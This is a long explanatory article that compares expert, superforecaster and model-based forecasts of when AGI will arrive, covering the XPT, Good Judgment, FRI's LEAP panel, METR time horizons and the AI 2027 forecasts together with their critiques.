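Cotra's model starts with a range of estimates of the computation needed to train a transformative AI, based partly on comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. It then estimates how much computation a developer could afford in each future year, given factors such as hardware prices and spending. If the amount for a given year would be enough according to a fifth of the estimates, the model gives a 20% chance that a developer could afford the necessary computation by then.

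Hadshar kept Cotra's estimates of how much computation was needed and replaced some of the other inputs with the superforecasters' medians. The chance of having enough computation came to about 3% by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 61% by 2100. The replaced inputs account for the whole difference from Cotra's 2020 figures, which were about 8%, 46% and 78%. Hadshar put the resulting median at about 2080, although a straight line between the 2050 and 2100 figures gives 2087. By 2022, Cotra had moved her median to 2040.

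Hadshar warned against reading the result as the superforecasters' opinion, since the model contains many assumptions they never endorsed. A superforecaster could expect computing to grow slowly and still think Cotra had greatly overestimated how much of it AGI would need.

### The survey after the tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the participants between November 2022 and February 2023. One question was directly about AGI and used nearly the same definition as Samotsvety had in September 2022. The median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The median was 25% among all experts and 20% among AI experts.

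The 13% is hard to reconcile with the tournament forecasts. A straight line between the superforecasters' 2050 and 2100 figures on the Bostrom question gives about 42% by 2070, more than three times as much. Part of the difference may come from who answered, since at most 31 of the survey's 78 superforecasters had forecast the Bostrom question. The survey also offered no reward for accuracy and involved no discussion.

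Some of the survey answers contradict each other. The survey defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. The median superforecaster gave this a 3.8% chance by 2070 but gave growth above 15% only a 3% chance by 2100, even though any such growth by 2070 would also count by 2100. The AI experts were less consistent, with 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. The medians would have been consistent if every respondent had been, so some people evidently answered quickly or interpreted the two questions differently. The 13% therefore deserves less weight than the forecasts from the tournament itself.

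### Good Judgment's forecast

Good Judgment's forecast began with the FTX Foundation's Future Fund, which had also asked Samotsvety about AGI. The fund wanted outsiders to test its beliefs about AI. For its prize competition, Beckstead and colleagues planned a separate panel of superforecasters, chosen by Good Judgment, who could recommend prizes that the fund had wrongly declined to award. They acknowledged that superforecasters had a track record only on shorter-term events, and compared them to "a lay jury of smart, calibrated, impartial people".

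The fund also started a project in which superforecasters would review Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, the same report that Samotsvety had discussed. When FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over the funding and recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, which also covered forecasts of when AGI would arrive. Carlsmith worked for Open Philanthropy, so it was paying for reviews of its own employee's work. The reviewers do not seem to have gone easy on him, as they put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 1%, against 5% in his report.

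In September 2022, 21 superforecasters wrote their reviews separately. Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, described what followed. Good Judgment moved the questions to a platform where the reviewers could challenge each other, and other superforecasters added forecasts of their own. It reopened the questions in May 2023 for a last round of updates and took the median of everyone's latest forecasts:

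| AGI exists by | Good Judgment, May 2023 | Future Fund, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2043 | 12% | 20% |
| 1 January 2070 | 40% | – |
| 1 January 2100 | 60% | 60% |

The panel's definition of AGI was almost word for word the fund's. The panel agreed with the fund on the chance of AGI by 2100 but gave a much lower chance for the next 20 years. Its 12% was close to 10%, the lower of the fund's two prize thresholds for 2043. A straight line between the panel's forecasts for 2070 and 2100 puts its median date at about 2085.

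The reviewers had also forecast whether, by 2070, it would be possible and financially feasible to build what Carlsmith calls APS systems, meaning AI systems with advanced abilities that can make plans and understand their strategic situation. The final median was 80%, twice the panel's figure for AGI by the same year and above Carlsmith's own 65%. Carlsmith pointed out that the two forecasts are technically compatible, but left open whether the definitions differ enough to justify such a large gap. Some gap is to be expected, because something can be feasible without anyone building it, and because the AGI question also required a transformation as profound as the arrival of cheap substitutes for human labour. The panel therefore gave a late date for AGI even though it thought powerful AI systems would probably be feasible this century.

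In September 2022 the reviewers' answers on APS systems ranged from 5% to 91.5%, with a median of 67.5%. The median was 75% among the ten AI experts and 60% among the 11 others, though two of the experts answered 9% and 10%. The rise to 80% by May 2023 could have come from the discussion, from the superforecasters who joined later or from new AI systems released in the meantime. The public table of individual answers leaves the AGI questions blank, so those answers can't be compared in the same way.

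The XPT closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The survey that followed it was under way when ChatGPT came out. Good Judgment collected its first reviews before the release, but its published AGI forecast includes updates made about six months afterward. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 by then, so unfamiliarity with these systems cannot explain the panel's 12% forecast.

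### Why the panels disagreed

Samotsvety and Good Judgment disagreed most sharply. Samotsvety gave AGI a 32% chance by late 2042, and Good Judgment gave it 12% by the start of 2043. The dates are only a few months apart and the definitions are nearly identical, so neither explains the gap. Even the lowest forecast among Samotsvety's 11 members, 10%, was close to Good Judgment's median.

Differences in how closely the panels engaged with the arguments about AI don't explain much of the gap between their forecasts either. Samotsvety had discussed Carlsmith's report, but Good Judgment's original reviewers had to write reviews of it, and nearly half of them counted as AI experts. The superforecasters who joined later may have read less.

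The choice of people probably mattered more. 80,000 Hours notes that Samotsvety's members are selected for interest in AI, and the team leans towards effective altruism. But even the five members outside the core of that movement gave a 26% chance of AGI within 20 years, more than double Good Judgment's figure. Either these five had absorbed the team's views or Samotsvety attracted people who already expected AGI early. Nobody tested this by having randomly picked superforecasters spend the same weeks in the same discussions.

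The forecasts from Good Judgment and the XPT were closer than their headline numbers. Linear interpolation between the years the XPT asked about puts its superforecasters' chance of Bostrom affirming AGI at about 14% by 2043 and 42% by 2070. Good Judgment's figures for those years were 12% and 40%. Some of this agreement may be luck, since the XPT panel was forecasting a philosopher's verdict and Good Judgment's panel an economic transformation. The two panels also drew on similar people, because the XPT chose its superforecasters for their results in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments.

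The XPT survey's 13% by 2070 is the outlier, likely in part because its forecasters spent less time on the question. Good Judgment's original reviewers had worked through a long report about advanced AI, and its panel could discuss the AGI question and return to it months later. The XPT's superforecasters answered the survey alone after a tiring tournament on many other subjects. Good Judgment's panel had also seen GPT-4 by the time it finished, and we can't separate that effect from the effect of more careful thought.

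Experience with AI may also explain why the XPT's experts gave earlier dates than its superforecasters, but the experts were not a neutral sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to XPT report figures quoted by a commenter under the announcement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on the 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

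## What do superforecasters and experts on the LEAP panel say in 2026?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys the LEAP panel about once a month. In spring 2026, the panel's superforecasters and AI experts both gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100, as judged by a majority of the panel. If AGI does arrive by then, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. Including the possibility that it does not arrive this century moves the experts' median to about 2057.

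### Who is on the panel

FRI plans to run LEAP for at least three years and repeat some questions every year to track how each person's forecasts change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. Of these, 119 worked on AI policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry and 68 were economists. FRI looked for people whom policymakers would likely consult, such as highly cited researchers and staff of well-known think tanks. Twenty of the industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. LEAP's expert figures are based on far more people than those of the XPT, in which fewer than ten AI experts answered each AGI question.

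The panel also has 60 superforecasters, most of whom earned the title in the IARPA contest, and about 1,400 members of the US public. Most of the public group had put a lot of effort into earlier FRI studies. FRI weights their answers to match the US population on traits such as age, income, education and political party.

Only 280 of the roughly 4,000 people on FRI's four lists of candidates, or 7%, completed a survey. Most of the other 59 experts probably came through recommendations. The experts who took part differed from those FRI invited. About 28% of participants had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and staff of leading AI companies made up 8% of participants, compared with 18% of those invited.

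FRI corrected for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups and less to overrepresented ones, and its main results barely changed. But weighting can't correct for traits that FRI did not measure. If people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to answer surveys about AI, their views will still count for too much. FRI does not weight the superforecasters' responses.

Experts receive about $167 per survey. Superforecasters receive half as much, although they spend twice as long on it (a median of 90 minutes, compared with 44 for experts). FRI also pays prizes for accuracy, which it measures with the Brier score for yes-or-no questions and a different rule when panelists give a range of figures. For example, suppose a panelist gives 20% as her lower quartile for the share of US work hours that AI will assist with in 2030, meaning she thinks there is a 25% chance that the figure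 will be 20% or less. If the true figure is 30%, her penalty is a quarter of the 10-point gap, or 2.5. If it is 10%, her penalty is three quarters of the gap, or 7.5. The penalty for guessing too high is three times the penalty for guessing too low by the same amount, so she does best by giving her honest lower quartile. Prizes for questions about 2050 would come too late to motivate accuracy.

Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing, and in the first three surveys they wrote 1.7 million words, more than 600,000 of them from experts and superforecasters. When FRI asked how far AI would get by 2030, panelists who expected fast progress cited the steady gains from larger models and the chance that AI would speed up its own improvement. Those who expected slow progress cited energy shortages and a lack of good training data. One expert called the fastest of FRI's scenarios "unhinged".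 Another argued that bottlenecks matter more as everything around them speeds up, just as a congested canal costs the world more when shipping grows.

### The AGI question in Wave 8

FRI asked the panel about AGI in its eighth survey, Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercially available system would have to meet two conditions:

- It can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
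- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The word "every" makes this definition hard to meet. An AI that outperformed nearly all accountants, programmers and translators would still fail if good architects did better. A system that a company kept for its own use would not count either. The limit on cost is looser than the Future Fund's, which was $25 an hour. If a lawyer's work costs $100 an hour, an AI that did the same work for $500 would qualify.

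A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey gives a different definition, the first year in which an AI on the market outperforms the best human at nearly all non-physical work. Beating the best human is harder than beating the 90th percentile, though the footnote sets no limit on cost. The panelists' dates are probably based on the longer definition, because the summary presents them together, and the footnote may describe another question in the same survey. If panelists answered the footnote's version, their dates would refer to a more capable AI.

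The median answers from the two groups were:

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that most panelists agree AGI exists before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| If so, 25% chance by | 2039 | not given |
| If so, 50% chance by | 2050 | 2047 |
| If so, 75% chance by | 2065 | not given |

The superforecasters' median is three years earlier than the experts', which reverses the usual order on this panel. In the first three surveys, the superforecasters predicted less progress in 86% of the cases where the two groups clearly disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the same tendency in Wave 4, from late 2025, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The three-year gap is small compared with the 26 years between the experts' own quartiles, so it is safer to conclude that the two groups now roughly agree.

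The range from 2039 to 2065 also understates the experts' uncertainty as a group. When FRI writes that the median expert gives a 25% chance of something, it normally means the median of the experts' lower quartiles. The range then describes a typical expert's uncertainty and leaves out the disagreement between experts. Across the first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues found that this disagreement accounted for 51% of the total variation in forecasts and each person's own uncertainty for 49%. If the same split held for AGI, the range for the whole group would be about 40% wider.

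### Converting the dates

The dates in the table assume that AGI comes before 2100. To get the ordinary chance of AGI by a given year, multiply the two answers together:

P(AGI by year) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by year, if before 2100)

For the experts this gives:

| By | Calculation | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 0.8 × 0.25 | 20% |
| 2050 | 0.8 × 0.50 | 40% |
| 2065 | 0.8 × 0.75 | 60% |
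| 2100 | 0.8 × 1 | 80% |

The experts' forecast reaches a 50% chance of AGI between 2050 and 2065. A straight line between those years puts it at about 2057, and the same method gives a 25% chance by about 2042. The superforecasters' figures imply a 40% chance by 2047, but their ordinary median cannot be calculated without their quartiles. If their curve had the same shape as the experts', that median would be around 2054.

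These conversions are rough because they combine the middle answers to two questions, and the middle answers may come from different people. Imagine a panel of three:

| Panelist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Median date if so |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 2060 |
| B | 80% | 2040 |
| C | 50% | 2050 |

The middle answers are 80% and 2050, which give a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), but nobody on the panel gave both. C's chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 50%, or 25%. B reaches 40% in 2040, so B's chance by 2050 is higher and might be 55%. A's is below 47.5% and might be 35%. With these values, the middle of the three chances is 35%, five points below the 40% calculated from the middle answers.

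For the real panel, the error could make the date too early or too late. FRI could remove it by converting each panelist's answers separately and then taking the median. Until it publishes that figure, 2057 is best read as "the 2050s".

### Forecasting the panel's own verdict

LEAP has no outside authority to decide whether AGI exists, so FRI asked panelists to forecast what the panel itself would say. People often call this "intersubjective resolution", because the answer depends on a group's shared judgement. Murphy and colleagues use the term only for settling a question from the panel's own forecasts, under a scoring rule that compares each person's answers with other people's, such as the reciprocal scoring FRI used in the XPT. None of the first three surveys used intersubjective resolution in that sense, but the first included a question that the panel's own votes will settle, and it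 led to a dispute over what the answers meant.

FRI described three ways that AI might develop by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can handle almost all software jobs of up to five days. In the rapid scenario, AI can do years of research in days, weeks or months and write a prize-winning novel, and robots can fix the plumbing in any home. FRI then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match for reality at the end of 2030, and it plans to poll the panel that December.

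The average expert predicted that 23% would choose "rapid" and 28% would choose "slow", which leaves 49% for "moderate". These are predicted shares of votes, not probabilities. Someone who predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win the election. In the first version of their report, Murphy and colleagues mistakenly wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

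Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake, and titotal, another contributor, explained it in detail. Three similar questions had become mixed up:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer?
- What share of the panel will answer "rapid"?

FRI asked about the share, described the question in a footnote as if it were about the panel's choice, and reported the results as the chance of rapid progress. The three answers can be far apart. In titotal's example, a panelist thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress is rapid and 20% of the time if it isn't. Her chance that the panel will choose "rapid" is then

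0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

That is 13 points higher than the probability she gives to rapid progress. For the share of votes, titotal imagined a panel of 57 people. If progress were rapid, 49 of them would answer "rapid", and if it were not, 13 would. Under FRI's scoring rule for this type of question, a forecaster gets the best expected score by predicting the weighted average of the two, which is about 21 people, or 37% of the panel (titotal gives 20 people, or 35%). Under a rule based on absolute error, the best prediction would be 13 people, the likelier outcome.

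Assuming the experts understood the question, their prediction that 23% of the panel would answer "rapid" is compatible with very different beliefs about how likely rapid progress was. If they expected 90% of the panel to answer "rapid" when progress was rapid and 20% to do so when it wasn't, they thought rapid progress was only about 4% likely. If they expected 90% and 5%, they thought it was 21% likely. If they expected 60% and 5%, they thought it was 33% likely.

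Nobody knows how many panelists understood the question. The three scenarios took up more than three pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. According to titotal, the superforecaster David Mathers, who was on the panel, said he had misread the question. If most of the panel made the same mistake and gave their own chance of rapid progress, the original report was roughly right by accident.

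After the criticism, FRI corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the world is closest to the rapid scenario. FRI defended the design on the grounds that it wanted a question it could score, and that in 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, added that a forecast of the panel's view is useful even from someone with a fixed opinion, because it separates that person's opinion from what other experts are likely to conclude. He also argued that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings.

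titotal agreed that the other findings stood but thought that this question mattered more than most, since few others concerned AI progress as a whole. A better survey, on this view, would ask people directly how likely each scenario is and then add questions about the panel that FRI can score. The direct question would show what people believe, and the others would show how well they can forecast. That seems the best solution, and the cost is only a slightly longer survey.

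Bouchard also complained that the slow scenario involves a lot of progress, including household robots, and that panelists had no way to choose anything slower. The correction does not address this. Someone who expected very little progress would still have had to predict votes for "slow", so the 28% covers everything from near-stagnation to robots that can unload a dishwasher. Bouchard thought that most experts would call the slow scenario unlikely if FRI asked about it alone, and personally put its chance well below 0.1%. That looks far too low for the scenario's software tasks, given what AI systems could do by 2026, but the robots are harder to judge.

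Good Judgment, which maintains the pool from which FRI recruited LEAP's superforecasters, has also objected to FRI's summary of the Wave 5 survey, which included a question about when AI would beat superforecasters' results on a forecasting benchmark. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment argued that FRI's blog post left out nuance that was in the full report. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in how people answer the benchmark question.

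The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids the main problem, because FRI asked for the probability that most panelists would agree, not for a share of votes. It still combines two things, whether AGI will exist and whether the panel will recognise it. The effect is much smaller here because the probability is high. Take someone who thinks AGI before 2100 is 85% likely and, as in titotal's example, expects the panel to be right 90% of the time if AGI exists and wrong 20% of the time if it doesn't. Her answer would be

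0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.80

So an 80% answer could come from someone whose own probability is 85%.

The dates could also be off by a few years. Experts may argue about whether a system qualifies long after it first meets the definition, so a majority may not agree that AGI has arrived until years later. FRI has committed to only three years of surveys, so a vote in 2050 may never take place, and panelists had to imagine how some future group of experts would vote.

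### When AI can do a day's work

FRI also asked for forecasts that can be checked much sooner. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tracks each AI's "time horizon", which is the length of the software tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled human. When Wave 8 opened, the best AI had a time horizon of about 1.5 hours at an 80% success rate.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
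|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| 50% chance of eight-hour tasks at 80% success by | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model to its results, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already about the level the panel expected for the end of the year. In Wave 4, too, a new model soon overtook the experts' forecast for a coding benchmark.

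The forecast dates for eight-hour tasks imply that growth in the length of tasks AI can complete will slow markedly. In the first survey, one expert wrote that METR's results implied growth of 4 to 10 times a year, and Murphy and colleagues commented that the true rate was probably within that range, though very uncertain. At four times a year, the 5.3-fold increase from 1.5 hours to eight would take about 14 months, until mid-2027. Starting from the Mythos result, it would take about eight months, until early 2027. The superforecasters' median of 2028 is somewhat later than these dates, and the experts' median of 2030 is much later. A panelist might reasonably expect growth to slow, since long tasks are harder to test and AI companies may run short of money or computing power, but a 2030 date would require growth to fall far below its recent rate.

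The experts' median date for AGI is 20 years after their date for eight-hour tasks, and the superforecasters' is 19 years after theirs. Both groups evidently think AI will complete a day's programming most of the time long before it outperforms strong professionals in every desk job. The AGI definition is much more demanding than METR's tasks, which cover one field and come with clear instructions. It also includes jobs such as managing people or arguing a case in court, where there is less data to learn from and success is harder to measure. But the length of the gap depends on the forecasters' judgement of how hard those other jobs are, which METR's measurements do not test.

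### The Technological Richter Scale

In Wave 8, FRI also repeated a question from LEAP's first survey for the first time, which provides the best evidence of how the panel's views have changed. The question uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecasting writer Nate Silver proposed for ranking inventions by their effect on society. Like the earthquake scale, it is roughly logarithmic, so each step up means a much larger effect. Panelists estimated the chance that AI's impact will have reached each level by the end of 2040.

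| Level | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7: technology of the month, year or decade | a leading brand of windscreen wipers, the VCR, credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8: technology of the century | electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9: technology of the millennium | agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10: an event that alters the fate of the planet | the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

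The first row is what remains after subtracting the published figures for levels 8 to 10.

The same 264 experts and superforecasters answered this question in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. The experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters' most common choice for the most likely level changed from a technology of the decade in 2025 to a technology of the century in 2026.

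Over those nine months, about 15% of people raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered theirs by more than one level, and the other 74% stayed within one level of their first answer. The rise in the averages is therefore fairly small. The superforecasters started lower than the experts and moved about twice as far, which closed most of the gap between the groups.

This question is looser than the one about AGI, and FRI will never score it because it considers the answer inherently subjective. On average, experts give a 35% chance that AI will be at least as important as agriculture by the end of 2040, compared with about a 22% chance of AGI by then, based on the conversion above. The comparison is rough because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians, but it suggests that some experts think AI could become that important before it meets LEAP's definition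 of AGI.

The superforecasters were also the most positive about AI's effects. When FRI asked about AI's overall effect on the US over the next 20 years, 69.8% of superforecasters expected it to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. About half of the superforecasters thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with about two thirds of both experts and the public.

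### The surveys after Wave 8

FRI has published two further surveys, in which panelists forecast what would happen if AI progress by 2030 were slow or rapid. Neither survey gives a new date for AGI. Panelists take the scenarios as given and no longer have to predict how their colleagues will vote, which avoids the earlier dispute.

Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about risks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance of a global catastrophe related to AI by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. A global catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.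 Such restrictions could directly affect the AGI forecast, since LEAP's definition of AGI requires a commercially available system.

Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July, covered the benefits of AI. The rapid scenario describes AI that can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, which in most respects is more than LEAP's definition of AGI requires. If that happens, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. That is more than double their recent rate of about 2%, but far below the 15% that FRI used to define transformative AI in its survey after the XPT. The median expert gave a 10% chance that advanced economies would grow by 10% or more that year. For emerging and developing economies, the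 median forecast was close to 6%, about their growth rate in the 2000s.

Some panelists argued that AI could even hurt poorer countries by bringing manufacturing back to rich ones. Others doubted that new treatments would do much for people without working health systems. The median expert therefore seems to expect AI that can do almost any job to arrive long before it transforms the economy.

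## How do some top forecasters turn AI progress data into a date?

Eli Lifland ran Samotsvety's 2022 survey, which pooled probabilities from its members. For his later forecasts, he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small research group, build models instead. They take a measured trend in AI performance, decide how good an AI would have to be to do a certain job, and calculate when the trend will reach that level. The job is usually coding at an AI company, because they expect the automation of coding to speed up all later progress towards AGI.

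A model lets readers see each assumption and replace the ones they disagree with, whereas Samotsvety gave no reasons for its members' individual forecasts. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also gives a "best guess" that extrapolating trends has worked better in the past than intuition alone. But the forecasters still have to choose the trend, the endpoint and the shape of the curve leading to it, and these choices can move the date by years.

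### The forecast behind AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI in 2024, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI automates coding in early 2027 and far surpasses humans within about a year. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) gave numerical estimates of when this might happen.

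Some top forecasters predict when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. An AI company has one when 5% of its computing power can run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 100 engineers would need to run 3,000 such agents. The definition covers writing code and running experiments, but not choosing which experiments to run.

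In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the team worked on its timelines forecast late in the project, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. The story therefore did not come from the forecast, which he described as mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning. The forecast used two methods.

The simpler method, time-horizon extension, projects METR's trend forward. In March 2025 the best AI could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this time horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 10 years of human work, with an 80% range of one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months. They then added about four months to the projected date for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one month because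 companies have better AI internally than they release.

Their work-year has 2,000 hours, so Lifland's 10 years is 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times the starting horizon. Reaching it takes 16.3 doublings. At 4.5 months per doubling, the horizon would reach 10 years in spring 2031, and the adjustments for cost and internal AI move the date to about mid-2031. Lifland's published median for this method was 2027.

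Two further assumptions explain the gap. Lifland gave a 45% chance that growth would be "superexponential", with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. He also assumed that AI would speed up AI research along the way. With Lifland's median inputs, the effects are:

| | AI does not speed up research | AI speeds up research |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | mid-2031 | September 2028 |
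| Each doubling takes 10% less time | mid-2028 | January 2027 |

The AI Futures Project later calculated the dates on the right, and those on the left follow from the arithmetic above. Either assumption alone brings the date forward by about three years, and both together by more than four.

### Benchmarks, gaps and FutureSearch's estimates

Lifland preferred the other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which human experts spend up to eight hours. The forecasters estimated when an AI would match the best human on these tasks. They then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, each missing ability would take.

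Two professional forecasters from FutureSearch made separate estimates of the gaps. These are the medians in months:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a human about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
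| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch expected AI to reach month-long tasks sooner than Lifland and Jurkovic did, but its estimates for the remaining gaps add up to 62 months, compared with 25 for Lifland and 17 for Jurkovic. These sums show where the forecasters disagree, but they are not forecasts of calendar time, because the model assumes that AI will speed up research, and because the median of a total is usually higher than the total of the medians when each estimate has a long upper tail.

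The largest disagreement was about feedback. RE-Bench scores an AI's work whenever it asks, and FutureSearch pointed out that AI agents asked 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. An AI that succeeds by trying many small changes and checking the score each time may struggle on a real project, where nobody can immediately tell whether the work is good. Lifland shared some of this worry but thought an AI able to handle month-long projects would already have learned to cope with poor feedback.

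The published forecasts for a superhuman coder were:

| Median (80% range) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025–after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026–after 2050) |
| Overall view | 2030 (2026–after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027–after 2050) |

The overall forecasts account for things the models leave out. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch, which used three forecasters for its overall figures, says it added a year because governments might intervene, China might invade Taiwan, and AI companies might stumble or put other products first. None of the three overall medians was 2027, the year in the story's title. The authors chose it as one of the most likely single years, which is a weaker claim than calling it the median.

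A list of gaps can also be incomplete. *Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps as soon as AI closes the old ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real coding work, but that the pattern still deserved attention. The forecasters allowed for this problem in the "anything else" row, where FutureSearch's figure was almost three times Lifland's.

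### titotal's critique of the curve

titotal, the Effective Altruism Forum contributor who later criticised LEAP's scenario question, is a computational physicist. In June 2025 titotal published a long critique of the *AI 2027* model, after going through its code. The main target was the superexponential curve. If the initial doubling time is T and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, then n doublings take

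T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 10 × T. With T at 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. This happens regardless of the starting horizon or the horizon a superhuman coder needs. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median moved only to 2035, and the most likely date was still mid-2026.

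titotal found little support for this particular curve. The authors had argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks might be easier than going from one day to two days. titotal doubted this, because AI learns from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones. METR's data did show faster growth since 2024, but many curves could describe that. titotal fitted two of them to the data, each with three adjustable parameters, and they matched it about equally well. By 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

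The critique also found errors outside the curve. The forecast included a graph of RE-Bench scores to predict when AI would match the best human, but the code did not use it, relying instead on dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. A widely shared graph of the time-horizon forecast did not come from the model. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI research in 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%.

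Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They accepted that the shared graph was misleading, withdrew one of their arguments for superexponential growth, and agreed that the RE-Bench step might be unnecessary. But they defended the general approach because they thought it better to estimate important factors that have no data yet than to leave them out. They also still found superexponential growth plausible, since going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. They considered the model the least bad one available, but expected titotal to disagree and guessed that titotal might prefer METR's simpler model.

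Lifland responded to the nanosecond test by arguing that the chance of superexponential growth depends on the starting horizon, so anyone who lowers that horizon should lower the chance too. His May 2025 revision made superexponential growth more likely to begin as horizons lengthen, and allowed for uncertainty in how quickly the doublings shorten. This answers the test but does not show that the curve is right.

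Newer data has not settled the question either. With the April 2025 inputs and no effect of AI on research, the horizon would reach 3.1 hours in about July 2026 if doublings were steady, or in May 2026 if each doubling took 10% less time than the last. METR's 3.1-hour result for Claude Mythos came in May 2026, which matches the superexponential curve. This is weak evidence, though, because the predictions are only two months apart, METR has changed its set of tasks since the 15-minute measurement, and a slightly shorter constant doubling time would give the same result. The two curves differ widely only at horizons that METR has not yet measured.

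### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced the *AI 2027* model with the AI Futures Model. Its first milestone, the Automated Coder, is slightly easier to reach than a superhuman coder. An Automated Coder is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The model tracks "effective compute", the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of its software. If a company doubles its computing power and also improves its software so that the same result takes half as much computing power, its effective compute quadruples. In most of the group's simulations, better software contributes more to progress towards AGI than extra computing power does.

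The calculation has four steps:

1. Extend METR's trend to the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and work out how much effective compute that implies.
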